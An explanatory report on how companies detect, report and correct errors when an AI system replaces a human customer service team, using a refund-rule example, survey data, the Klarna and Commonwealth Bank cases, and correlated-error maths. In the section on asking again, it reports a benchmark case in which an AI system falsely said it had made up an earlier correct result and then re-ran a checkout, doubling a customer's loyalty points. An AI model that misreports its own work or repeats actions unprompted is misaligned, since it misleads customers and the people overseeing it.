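# Catching and correcting errors when one AI system replaces a customer service team

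## How a service team catches mistakes

A customer service team answers customers' questions and sorts out their problems with orders, payments and accounts. The people who do this by phone, chat or email are called human agents, and each conversation between a customer and the service is called a contact. Human agents mostly work from written guidance on what the company owes its customers and what an agent may grant without asking for approval.

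Customer service teams spend the day with customers who have a problem, so they are often the first in a company to hear that a product is faulty, a bill is wrong, or the guidance itself contains a mistake. Error-catching should follow, which means detecting a wrong answer, action or policy, reporting it to someone who can act, and correcting it.

Companies have begun to use AI systems to answer customers' questions. These systems are built on language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Such a system may answer well on average and still leave the company worse at noticing wrong answers.

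### One wrong refund rule

Suppose an online shop's terms of sale promise a full refund on anything returned within 30 days of delivery, but an employee rewriting the call centre's guidance types "30 days from the order date". Parcels take about a week to arrive, so human agents who follow the guidance correctly now refuse refunds to customers who return something in the last week of the promised period.

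Then a customer objects and reads out the sentence from the terms of sale. The human agent, who has refused four refunds like hers this week, looks up the terms while she waits and finds that they contradict his guidance. He asks the colleague at the next desk, who had the same argument on Tuesday and paid the refund as a goodwill gesture without telling anyone. He then escalates the case to his team leader. Escalation means moving a case to someone with more authority or skill. The team leader can approve this one refund but cannot change the guidance, so she writes to the manager responsible for returns. The manager corrects the guidance and notifies every human agent. Finally, somebody checks the refunds that the shop has refused since the bad edit and repays the customers whose requests fell within 30 days of delivery.

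Detecting the mistake took a customer who objected and a human agent who doubted the rule. The agent reported it to the team leader, who passed it on to the manager. Correcting it meant fixing the guidance and returning the money, and a company can easily do one without the other. If the shop had only fixed the sentence in the guidance, it would have stopped making new mistakes but kept the money from the old ones. The colleague at the next desk also detected the mistake and corrected it for one customer, but he didn't report it, so the rule stayed wrong for everybody else.

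Four groups can detect a mistake in a staffed service. The customer sees only one case but knows things the company may not, such as the day the parcel came. The human agent sees dozens of cases and can notice that the same argument keeps coming up. A supervisor, such as the team leader, hears from several human agents and sees the exceptions they ask for. The quality reviewer listens to or reads a sample of contacts and scores them against a checklist. Some groups are better placed than others to catch a given mistake. A quality reviewer whose checklist comes from the faulty guidance, for example, would mark all the wrong refusals as correct. The example is also favorable in assuming that human agents pass on what they notice, and research is needed to show how often they do.

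### What an AI system consists of, and three ways to use it

An AI system for customer service has four main parts. The language model reads the customer's message and writes a reply. The company's instructions set the model's tone, its limits and the cases it must hand off. Company documents, such as help articles and policies, supply the facts. Software searches them for passages relevant to the customer's question and adds those to the model's input. Software tools let the model look up an order, change an address or issue a refund.

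The shop's mistake could come from any of four places. The policy document might wrongly give the order date, an instruction might paraphrase the policy badly, a refund tool might count the days from the wrong timestamp, or the model might misread a correct document. Whoever corrects the mistake has to know which of these caused it.

The human agent in the example grew suspicious partly because he remembered the earlier refusals. An AI system normally starts each conversation from the same instructions and documents, and has no memory of its conversations with other customers unless the company builds one.

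Companies use these systems in three arrangements, and they differ in who is left to hear the customer object.

In the mildest arrangement, AI suggests a reply or finds the relevant policy, and a human agent decides what to tell the customer. Fortune (2026) cites a 2023 study led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which such an assistant raised the hourly productivity of more than 5,000 support agents by an average of 14%. Mistakes can still be caught in all four places, though an agent in a hurry may accept a suggestion without questioning it.

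A further step is to have human agents supervise the AI. The system drafts replies or carries out actions, and agents either approve them or watch several conversations at once and step in when needed. An agent still sees the contact, but how many mistakes they catch depends on how closely they can watch at that pace.

Where AI replaces most human agents, the system answers customers directly. A person sees a conversation only after a handover, when the AI system transfers it to a human agent. If the system tells a customer that her 30 days are up and she believes it, no employee learns of the conversation unless someone looks for it.

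Fully replacing a service team with AI is still less common than using AI for part of the work. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 550 senior decision-makers, lists tools that assist human agents among the dominant uses, along with conversational interfaces and automated status updates. Fully autonomous service, from the first message to the solution, remained limited in scale. The share of organisations reporting any use of AI in customer service fell from 95% to 54% in a year, which Roland Berger attributes to a more realistic understanding of what such use involves. If that is right, the number of human agents is a better guide to how far AI has replaced staff than whether an organisation says it uses AI.

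### How far replacement has gone

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the most recent survey figures, which are modest. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 275 service and support leaders, and 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months. If all 275 organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined staff.

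The share has hardly changed in a year. Gartner (2025) asked 321 leaders a similar question in October 2025. Of these, 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, and 55% had stable staffing while handling more customers. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the first quarter of 2027, while 85% were giving human agents wider responsibilities.

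Layoffs are only one way a team shrinks. In the survey that Gibson describes, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business, while 20% used forced reductions. A team that doesn't replace people who leave also loses people who would have noticed mistakes, but without an announcement, and perhaps without anyone asking what those people used to catch.

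According to Gibson, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11% said theirs planned to within 18 months. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. The 7% is about a third of the 21% that made such cuts, so the forecast is not unreasonable. But the earlier reductions may not all have been due to AI, and a company that rehires may have found that its service was bad or may just have more customers.

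Headcount data, like the surveys, show a real but so far small decline. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight consecutive quarters, and in none of the other 62 quarters since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing does not prove that chatbots caused the decline, but Revelio Labs also found that call centre jobs in middle-income countries, which used to track other office jobs, stalled or fell after ChatGPT appeared while other office jobs kept growing.

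Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* cites the Philippines, where employment in the sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. But much of that growth may have come before language models, and employment there can grow as work moves in from other countries, even if the worldwide total shrinks.

Some companies have cut their support staff by more than the average. Salesforce's chief executive said in an interview, quoted by Customer Experience Dive, that the business software company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 people to about 5,000.

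### Klarna

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company that in early 2024 launched an AI customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists the results the two companies announced for the first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna took as a sign that the assistant resolved problems more accurately. Direct Selling News noted at the time that customers could still choose a live agent.

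Of these figures, only the drop in repeat inquiries bears on mistakes, and it is ambiguous because customers don't come back if their problem is solved or if they believe a wrong refusal. The comparison also depends on what the service was like before. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, criticising older-style customer service for relying on outsourced agents with "limited product knowledge" who "followed rigid templates". Human agents who must stick to a template have little opportunity to question a refund rule. If the description fits Klarna's own contractors, the company had less error-catching to lose than the shop in the example.

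In a February 2025 post that DesignRush reproduces, Siemiatkowski wrote that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans" and promised that Klarna would become the best at offering a person to speak to. In May he announced a hiring effort so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the recruits would work remotely and choose their hours, as Uber drivers do. It also says that Klarna still outsourced work to a "few thousand human agents" and hoped that the recruits would eventually replace them.

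Many commentators read the hiring as an admission of failure, which Siemiatkowski denied. In an interview that OODA Loop excerpts, he said the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. By the third quarter of 2025, he claimed it did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. The 2024 figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month for each human agent replaced, and the 2025 figures about 1,600 errands. Either an errand takes much more work than a conversation, or Klarna changed how it converts workload into agents.

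As of early 2026, Klarna's assistant took the easy questions, while human agents, some of them recruited from among its own customers, provided what Siemiatkowski described as a "VIP experience". In the podcast interview that Customer Experience Dive summarises, he conceded that there had been "too much focus on cost". Fortune (2026) reported from the same podcast that he expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 by not replacing people who leave. But *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue as US growth speeds* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that he said a growing share of those who remain will support customers.

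Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, has more information about catching errors than any of the interviews. Customers can complain to the AI assistant itself, and if it cannot resolve the matter they can ask for a human agent or a callback. After a phone call or chat, Klarna asks customers whether it resolved the issue and how satisfied they were. Staff sort each complaint by its main cause and look for trends, and senior managers review monthly reports. Klarna also encourages all employees to write up problems they notice, each with a proposed solution, an accountable owner and evidence of success.

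On paper, this covers detection, reporting and correction. But the description does not give the number of mistakes each channel caught, and Klarna says it has set no time-bound, outcome-oriented targets for its effects on consumers. Several of the channels also start when a customer complains or an employee notices a mistake, and the assistant has reduced the number of employees who could notice one.

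### Two expectations

People who worry about replacing a service team with AI expect to lose many independent observers. If 200 human agents all encounter the same wrong refund rule, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If one AI system takes over and only ten human agents remain to handle the cases it hands over, each with the same 2% chance, the chance of a report falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

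Both results rest on simplified assumptions. The 200 share the same training and guidance, so they overlook some of the same things, and the true figure for them is below 98%. The ten may see mostly angry customers with good arguments, which would push their figure up. The AI system also affects the answers themselves, because its errors are correlated. If it gives one customer a wrong answer, it is more likely to give the next customer the same one.

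People who favour replacement expect that sameness to help because errors would be uniform, recorded and quick to fix. In the staffed call centre, some agents refused the refund and others paid it as a favour, and after the manager's notice a few would have kept quoting the old rule from memory. An AI system that works from one document would refuse nearly everyone in the same way. If the shop keeps the conversations, it can search them for the customers it owes money. Changing one sentence in the document would change the answer for the next customer who asks.

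Both expectations can be right about the same company, because losing observers makes errors harder to detect and report, while uniform answers and good records make them easier to correct. The shop might take a year to learn that its rule is wrong and then fix it in an afternoon.

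## Finding out what the human team was catching

A company that replaces its customer service team loses whatever error-catching the team did, and it may have no record of that work. An agent's job description rarely mentions tasks such as noticing that the returns guidance contradicts the terms of sale. The first task is therefore to list this work, preferably while the people who do it are still employed and can explain it.

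### What human agents do besides answering

In the online shop, one human agent listened to a customer's unprompted objection, connected it with earlier calls and told his team leader. His colleague bent the rule. Researchers have studied these habits for decades, though more often in hospitals than in call centres.

*Organizational learning from customer feedback received by service employees* (2010) starts from the observations that customers give most of their feedback directly to the employee serving them, rather than through company surveys and complaint forms, and that employees tend to be reluctant to pass it on. To find out what makes them willing, the researchers first interviewed employees at several levels of two service firms. They then ran an experiment that varied whether the feedback was positive or negative, and whether the company would use it to improve the service or to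 evaluate performance. They also measured the participants' social capital, roughly the trust, shared aims and contacts they had at work.

Social capital made people more willing to report negative feedback that the company would use for evaluation, but it mattered less when the company would use the feedback to improve the service. An agent who has little trust in his managers might still tell them that customers hate the refund rule, as long as nobody will hold it against him. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and they may report less when they are busy.

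Researchers use the term "employee voice" for employees telling managers, unasked, about problems or improvements. In *When Do Employees Speak Up for Their Customers?*, Lam and Mayer (2014) tested whether employee voice is associated with better service, using a sample of 120 employees in housekeeping, catering and similar services at 38 hospitals. The employees rated their own autonomy and their concern for customers. A month later, their managers rated how much each employee spoke up about customer problems, including problems the customer hadn't noticed. Each hospital's chief executive and a vice president then rated the service.

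Hospitals where employees spoke up more had better service ratings from both the chief executive and the vice president, after the analysis adjusted for the hospital's size, the length of the service contract and how much the hospital encouraged good service. Without those adjustments, the correlation was 0.33 for the chief executives' ratings and 0.24 for the vice presidents', and the second is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 38 hospitals. Each executive also answered just one question. Speaking up could also not be the cause of the better ratings, because a manager who listens may both hear more suggestions and run a better service for other reasons. I think this is modest evidence that speaking up helps customers.

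Employees with more say over how they did their work also spoke up more, but only in hospitals that gave good service little recognition. Where the hospital rewarded good service, employees with little say spoke up about as much as the rest. *Feedback from the Front Line*, a University of Cambridge briefing by Urmetzer, Titz and colleagues, concludes from earlier research that employees who must keep to tight rules with customers are less likely to produce useful insights. Employees in a call centre that runs on scripts and rewards only short calls probably speak up less, so replacing them with an AI system would lose less of this feedback.

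### How much of it reaches a manager

Direct observation reflects less well on frontline staff. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The observers recorded 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 166 were obstacles such as missing medication, wrong information or broken equipment, and 28 were errors.

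For 93% of the obstacles, the nurses got what they needed for the patient and carried on without reporting the problem or looking into its cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, and extra for her colleagues, which could leave the other unit short. Only 7% of responses went further, even though the researchers counted anything that drew attention to the problem as going further. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* describes research by Tucker and colleagues with the same 7% figure and adds that the system changed in only one instance.

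The researchers had picked eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. But nurses already spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures, and 70% of those interviewed believed that their manager expected them to handle failures on their own. Many also took pride in doing so. One said that nurses on her floor had stopped suggesting changes because no one seemed to listen.

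Tucker and Edmondson expect similar behaviour from help-desk operators and some customer service staff, but the comparison is imperfect. A nurse can't overlook missing linen, whereas a human agent can apply a wrong refund rule all day without noticing, so problems may be harder to detect in a call centre. But a goodwill refund leaves a trace in the accounts, which borrowed linen usually doesn't.

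A workaround that nobody reports still helps the customer, as the goodwill refund did at the shop. If an AI system replaces the human agents and applies the rule as written, the company loses these unreported corrections as well as the agents' reports. Some of the customers whom a workaround would have helped will complain, which might expose the problem with the rule sooner, but others will leave without complaining.

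Fear and resignation also keep people quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. The topics they kept quiet about included problems with the organisation's processes or performance, or ideas for improving them (35% of the sample), and disagreements with company policies or decisions (22.5%). Their reasons included fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), fear of damaging relationships (27.5%), the belief that speaking up would change nothing (25%) and fear of punishment (22.5%).

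The participants were part-time MBA students who had jobs in fields such as consulting and finance and volunteered for a study about speaking up. One occasion was enough to count, so the 34 out of 40 does not measure how often problems go unreported. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Call centre agents have little power in most companies, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be bolder than the MBA students.

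Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 suggested that colleagues also knew about it and felt unable to raise it. When one employee keeps quiet, others often do too, so replacing 200 human agents with one AI system removes fewer than 200 independent chances that someone will report a problem.

Suppose that in half of all workplaces nobody reports anything, and in the other half each agent has a 4% chance of reporting a wrong rule. Each agent's average chance is still 2%, as in the earlier calculation. But the chance that at least one of 200 agents reports the rule, averaged over all workplaces, is now about 50%, compared with 98% when agents were independent. With ten agents left, it is about 17%. A manager needs to know which kind of workplace they have, because going from 200 agents to ten loses no reports where nobody was reporting, but elsewhere it cuts the chance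 of a report from almost 100% to about 34%.

What frontline staff learn from customers becomes updated guidance only if somebody puts it into words, and this seems to work best when staff have a moderate workload rather than a light or heavy one. Customer satisfaction and financial results tend to be better where guidance is updated. A company that freezes hiring before it launches an AI system may overload the remaining agents, see few reports from them and conclude that the team never caught much.

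### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Staff at the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, caught an error in the case for replacing them. In June 2025 the bank put an AI voice bot on its inbound enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. At the end of July the bank confirmed it was cutting 45 jobs, Reuters (2025) reported, while the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, put the total at 90. Information Age's *CBA replaces 90 support staff with AI chatbot* describes the other 45 as specialists who answered customers' messages.

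The bank claimed that the voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, union members at the bank reported that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

The union asked the bank for proof, but says the bank neither substantiated the 2,000 calls nor explained how it had selected the roles. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. Its *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* also asked members to send in evidence, including whether offshoring had increased their workloads or customer complaints.

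The bank reversed the cuts in August, before a hearing scheduled for the 25th. It told Information Age that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees, who could stay in their roles, seek another job at the bank or leave with a payout.

The bank's statement did not mention call volumes, but the union said management had admitted that it didn't properly consider that an increase in calls would continue for months. Lee also reported in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

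Both sides could have been right, because the voice bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons. Microsoft, which worked with the bank on its contact centre, puts the volume at 50,000 calls a day, or at least 250,000 a week. The claimed reduction was therefore under 1%, small enough for ordinary variation in call volume to hide it.

A saving of 2,000 calls a week also looks small for 45 jobs. Information Age reports that the bank has 2,400 contact centre staff. If they shared all the calls equally, 2,000 calls a week would be the work of 14 to 19 people, depending on whether the figure of 50,000 calls a day applies to weekends. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may cover different groups of staff and the voice bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on. But the bank presumably had better figures and could have done a more accurate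 check before announcing the cuts.

The managers who offered overtime must have known that the phones were busy, but it took a union and a tribunal case to get that information to someone who would act on it. The staff also had their jobs at stake, which gave them more reason to persist than a wrong refund rule would. The case is therefore weak evidence that human agents report everyday mistakes, but better evidence that they know things a business case for replacing them can leave out.

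One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked at the bank for 25 years. According to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*, she spent her last few years there writing scripts for the bank's "Bumblebee" chatbot and testing its replies. She expected the bank to redeploy her when that work ended. In October she told the annual general meeting that some of the jobs offered back were not the ones people had lost, and the chairman replied, "We made a mistake." Her job would have belonged in the bank's inventory both as part of the human team's work and as a check for errors in the new system.

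The bank kept automating, and Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that its new platform handles more than two million conversations a month. The bank said that in May 2026, 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That percentage doesn't measure how many of those customers got a correct answer.

### Taking the inventory

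The inventory starts with records of escalations, exceptions to rules, and corrections to policies or help articles. Exceptions include goodwill refunds, waived fees and any other case where someone overrode the system. The records should cover a full year, because some rules only cause trouble at Christmas or when prices change.

The company should sample escalations and exceptions at random, since people mostly remember the dramatic ones. A random sample of 100 escalations has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given cause that accounts for 3% of escalations. Policy corrections are usually rare enough that the company can include them all.

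For each case, the person compiling the inventory finds out who first noticed the mistake. The record may instead name the team leader who approved the refund, so this can mean reading the contact notes or asking staff. The person also records how the mistake was noticed, how long it took to tell someone who could act, and whether anyone compensated customers affected before it was noticed.

The last column is for whether anyone would still notice after the replacement. A "yes" should name the person or automatic check that would do it and the signal that would reach them. "The AI system will flag it" doesn't count unless somebody has built the flag and tested it. For the online shop, part of the inventory might look like this:

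| Mistake | Who noticed first, and how | What happened next | Would anyone still notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance counts the 30 days from the order date | A human agent, when a customer read out the terms of sale | The team leader told the returns manager, who corrected the guidance | Only if the AI system passes such objections to a person |
| A courier marks parcels as delivered a day early | A human agent, after several similar calls in a week | Agents allowed an extra day and told nobody | No, unless someone looks for patterns across conversations |
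| A discount code fails at checkout | Customers, who phoned within the hour | Agents alerted the web team | Yes, the web team gets an alarm when codes fail |
| Refunds go to closed bank accounts | The finance team, when payments bounced | Agents began to check account details | Yes, finance still sees the bounced payments |

Any "yes" that relies on a remaining human agent assumes that this person will still handle enough cases to recognise a mistake.

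Some workarounds were never logged, like the extra day in the second row. To find those, the company has to interview human agents and sit beside some of them for a shift, as the researchers did with the nurses. Urmetzer and colleagues offer a grid for such interviews that covers the service encounter, the customer relationship, technology, unmet needs, administration, marketing and anything else. For each topic, employees give their own view and say what they think customers feel. The researchers refined the grid through 18 interviews in a single case study, so it is more a sensible checklist than a proven method. The company could also ask agents which rules they regularly make exceptions to and what they have stopped reporting.

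People who may lose their jobs have reasons to exaggerate what they catch, or to say nothing. The experiment on customer feedback suggests keeping these interviews separate from performance reviews. Asking for specific cases with dates makes exaggeration easier to spot.

Comparing the interviews with the records also gives an estimate of how many mistakes both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the records contain 40 different mistakes and agents mention 30 in the interviews, of which 12 are also in the records. The agents then mentioned 12 of the 40 recorded mistakes, or 30%. If they mentioned the same share of all the mistakes the team noticed, the team noticed about 100, and 42 of those are on neither list. The estimate is probably too low, because agents will remember a mistake better if they reported it, which makes the two lists overlap more than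 they would by chance.

Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing from both lists and from the estimate. To find some of them, the company can take a random sample of ordinary contacts and compare the answers with the terms of sale rather than with the agents' guidance, which may be wrong. If the sample turns up many mistakes that are not in the inventory, the human team was missing a lot, and the company should not judge the AI system by assuming that answers the team didn't flag were correct.

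## How mistakes change when every customer gets the same system

A company can estimate its human team's error rate by checking a random sample of contacts against its terms of sale, and then compare that rate with the AI system's. Even if the two rates match, the services can differ in which customers get wrong answers and in whether asking again helps.

### Five wrong answers a day

Suppose a service has 200 human agents and handles 10,000 customer contacts a day, and 100 of those customers ask the same policy question, such as whether they can return an opened item. Each human agent, or the AI that replaces them, has a 5% chance of having misread the policy, and any that misread it give the wrong answer every time. These numbers are assumptions.

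The human team gives an average of five wrong answers a day. If the 100 customers reach 100 different agents who misread the policy independently, the team gives between one and nine wrong answers on about 97% of days, and it is practically impossible for all 100 answers to be wrong.

If one AI system replaces the team, the average is still five wrong answers a day, but the actual number is either zero, with a 95% chance, or 100, with a 5% chance. If the system misinterprets the policy, all 100 customers get a wrong answer every day until somebody corrects the error.

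A manager who watches only the overall error rate could miss the difference. Suppose the 10,000 contacts consist of 100 policy questions, each asked by 100 customers. Both arrangements average 500 wrong answers a day, but the human team gets every question wrong for a few customers, while the AI system gets about five questions wrong for everybody. The AI system's total is also harder to predict, with a standard deviation of about 218 wrong answers, compared with 22 for the team.

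The example covers only misreadings of the policy. If the policy document itself is wrong, like the shop's "30 days from the order date", human agents who follow it will all make the same mistake too.

### How much errors overlap

In practice, errors in both human teams and AI systems fall somewhere between fully independent and always shared. The correlation between two answerers' errors, r, measures where they fall. It is 0 if one answerer's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together.

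Let p be the chance that one answerer is wrong, and N the number of answerers. The expected share of answerers who are wrong is p, whatever the correlation. The variance of that share is

p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

The variance of an average of N answers is the sum of all N² covariances between them, divided by N². In N of these, an answerer is paired with itself, and the covariance is p(1 − p). In the other N(N − 1), two different answerers are paired, and the covariance is rp(1 − p). As the team grows, the first group's contribution to the variance, p(1 − p)/N, shrinks towards zero, while the second group's approaches rp(1 − p). A larger team therefore averages out individual mistakes but not shared ones.

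A group of N answerers with correlation r produces the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) fully independent people. For 200 human agents with a correlation of only 0.1, this effective number is about 9.6, and hiring more people could never raise it above 10.

The correlation also determines what a second opinion is worth. The chance that two answerers are both wrong is p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that a customer who got a wrong answer gets another one when she asks again:

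p + r(1 − p)

If human agents make mistakes independently and each gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, 95% of misinformed customers who ask again will get the right answer. An AI system that always repeats its answer would misinform all of them again.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the share who are wrong | Effective number of answerers (N = 200) | Chance that a second answer repeats the error |
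|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 percentage points | 200 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 19.5 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 1 | 21.8 | 1 | 100% |

Contradictory answers show a customer that something is wrong, even if the customer can't tell which answer is right. Among customers who ask independent human agents twice, 9.5% hear two different answers. If ten of the 100 customers ask twice, about one a day has a reason to object. If an AI system always gives the same answer, none of them hears a contradiction, and a customer who double-checks a wrong answer becomes more confident in it.

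But half of those contradictions start with the right answer. Some customers who were correctly told they could return the item will ask again, hear that they can't, and give up.

### Human agents also fail together

Human agents share training and guidance, so their mistakes are positively correlated. It is hard to say how strongly, but two American audits from 2004 suggest that the correlation can be high.

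GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, tested the public helpline of Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The helpline's human agents read from written scripts. GAO's staff asked six common questions 70 times each, according to Government Executive's *Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds* (2004). They got an accurate answer on 61% of the 420 calls, an inaccurate one on 29% and no answer on 10%.

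Another GAO audit tested the lines that doctors and other providers call with billing questions. Auditors called 34 call centres and asked each of four policy questions 75 times. Only 4% of the 300 answers were correct and complete, and 54% were incorrect. The question with the best results got five fully correct answers out of 75, and the one with the worst got one (American Medical News, 2004). A doctor who doubted an answer and called again would almost certainly have got another incorrect or incomplete one, though possibly from a different person.

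Whether this counts as correlation depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their average accuracy predicts, even if neither influences the other. The same is true of people. An analyst who already knows that the billing questions are hard, and expects 96% of the answers to fall short, would not be surprised by how often agents failed together.

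A manager usually doesn't know in advance which policies are hard, so planning should treat differences in difficulty as a source of correlation between agents' mistakes. Suppose human agents have a 2% chance of misreading each of 95 policies and a 62% chance of misreading each of the other five. The average is still 5%, but the correlation between agents' mistakes across all 100 policies is 0.36, and the effective number of independent agents drops from 200 to fewer than three.

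The effective number understates the team's ability to catch errors, because it measures how much the team's total varies, not how many people could object. On a hard policy, about 76 of the 200 human agents still give the right answer, and any of them might notice that a colleague told the customer something else.

### How consistently AI systems fail

An AI system can also contradict itself. A language model's output is usually partly random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Setting it to zero removes this deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences remain, for example because server load affects the order of the calculations.

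In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task. They ran 15 models five times on each of 26 simulated airline customer service tasks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their consistency score is 1 for a task on which a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36. Even recent models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

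Some models also did noticeably worse when Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. A customer who asks to "end my plan" might get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription". Most models still performed well when software tools failed. The models' most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

More recent tests show how often failures repeat. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems three times on each of 555 business tasks. A language model played the customer, and software checked both the replies and the changes to the company's records. The best system, built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded 85.5% of the time on average and completed 78.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If its failures had been independent from run to run, it would have completed about 63% of the tasks all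 three times.

In each of the last two runs, this system completed 480 tasks and failed another 75, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two runs. So 60 of the 75 failures, or 80%, recurred. The formula for asking again then gives a correlation of about 0.77, which is much closer to that of a single answerer than to that of an independent team. This estimate comes from one system, and some of the correlation comes from tasks that were simply hard.

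The 5% in the running example may also be optimistic. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas in these tests, and the 16 systems completed an average of 56% of its tasks in the first run. Everyday contacts are probably easier, since the benchmark includes ambiguous requests and customers who try to get around the rules.

Older models were less dependable, but they too tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of retail service tasks on a single try and 25% all eight times it tried them. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved only about 2% all eight times.

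*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports limited variation in average scores when three models each handled 100 simulated complaints five times. But an average can stay the same while individual customers get different results, as the 480 successes in both runs of the Gemini system show.

Asking again within the same conversation can create a new mistake. In a test that Banerjee and colleagues describe, an AI system took a payment and correctly told a simulated customer that she had earned 155 loyalty points. When she pressed for transaction details it didn't have, the system claimed to have made up the earlier result. It then ran the whole checkout again, which left her with 310 points.

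### Asking several models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that running several copies of an AI system and taking a vote adds little to the opinion of a single copy. In the study, copies of a small Llama model answered two-choice questions and bet on the answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 hardly helped.

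Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 without much loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but the answers were noticeably worse. Models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which many models may have learned from similar text, so the correlations could be lower for questions about company policies.

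A second AI system from another supplier might make many of the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Automatic graders, which are language models that score conversations against written criteria, may also share the errors of the system they grade.

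*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two reasons why models trained on the same data fail together. Retraining on the same data can help if a failure comes from randomness in the training procedure, but not if the data lack the relevant case. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has an unusual circumstance and the shared data hold 1,000 random cases. There is a 37% chance that none of those cases includes it, and then every model trained on the data may fail the same customers.

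The theorems are about training, but the distinction is also useful for a company's documents. If the AI system sometimes misreads a clear sentence, a second run may catch the error. If the returns policy doesn't mention gifts, or gives the wrong date, a hundred runs will all work from the same flawed policy.

### The debate over algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have studied the same problem among companies. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a shock like a crop disease.

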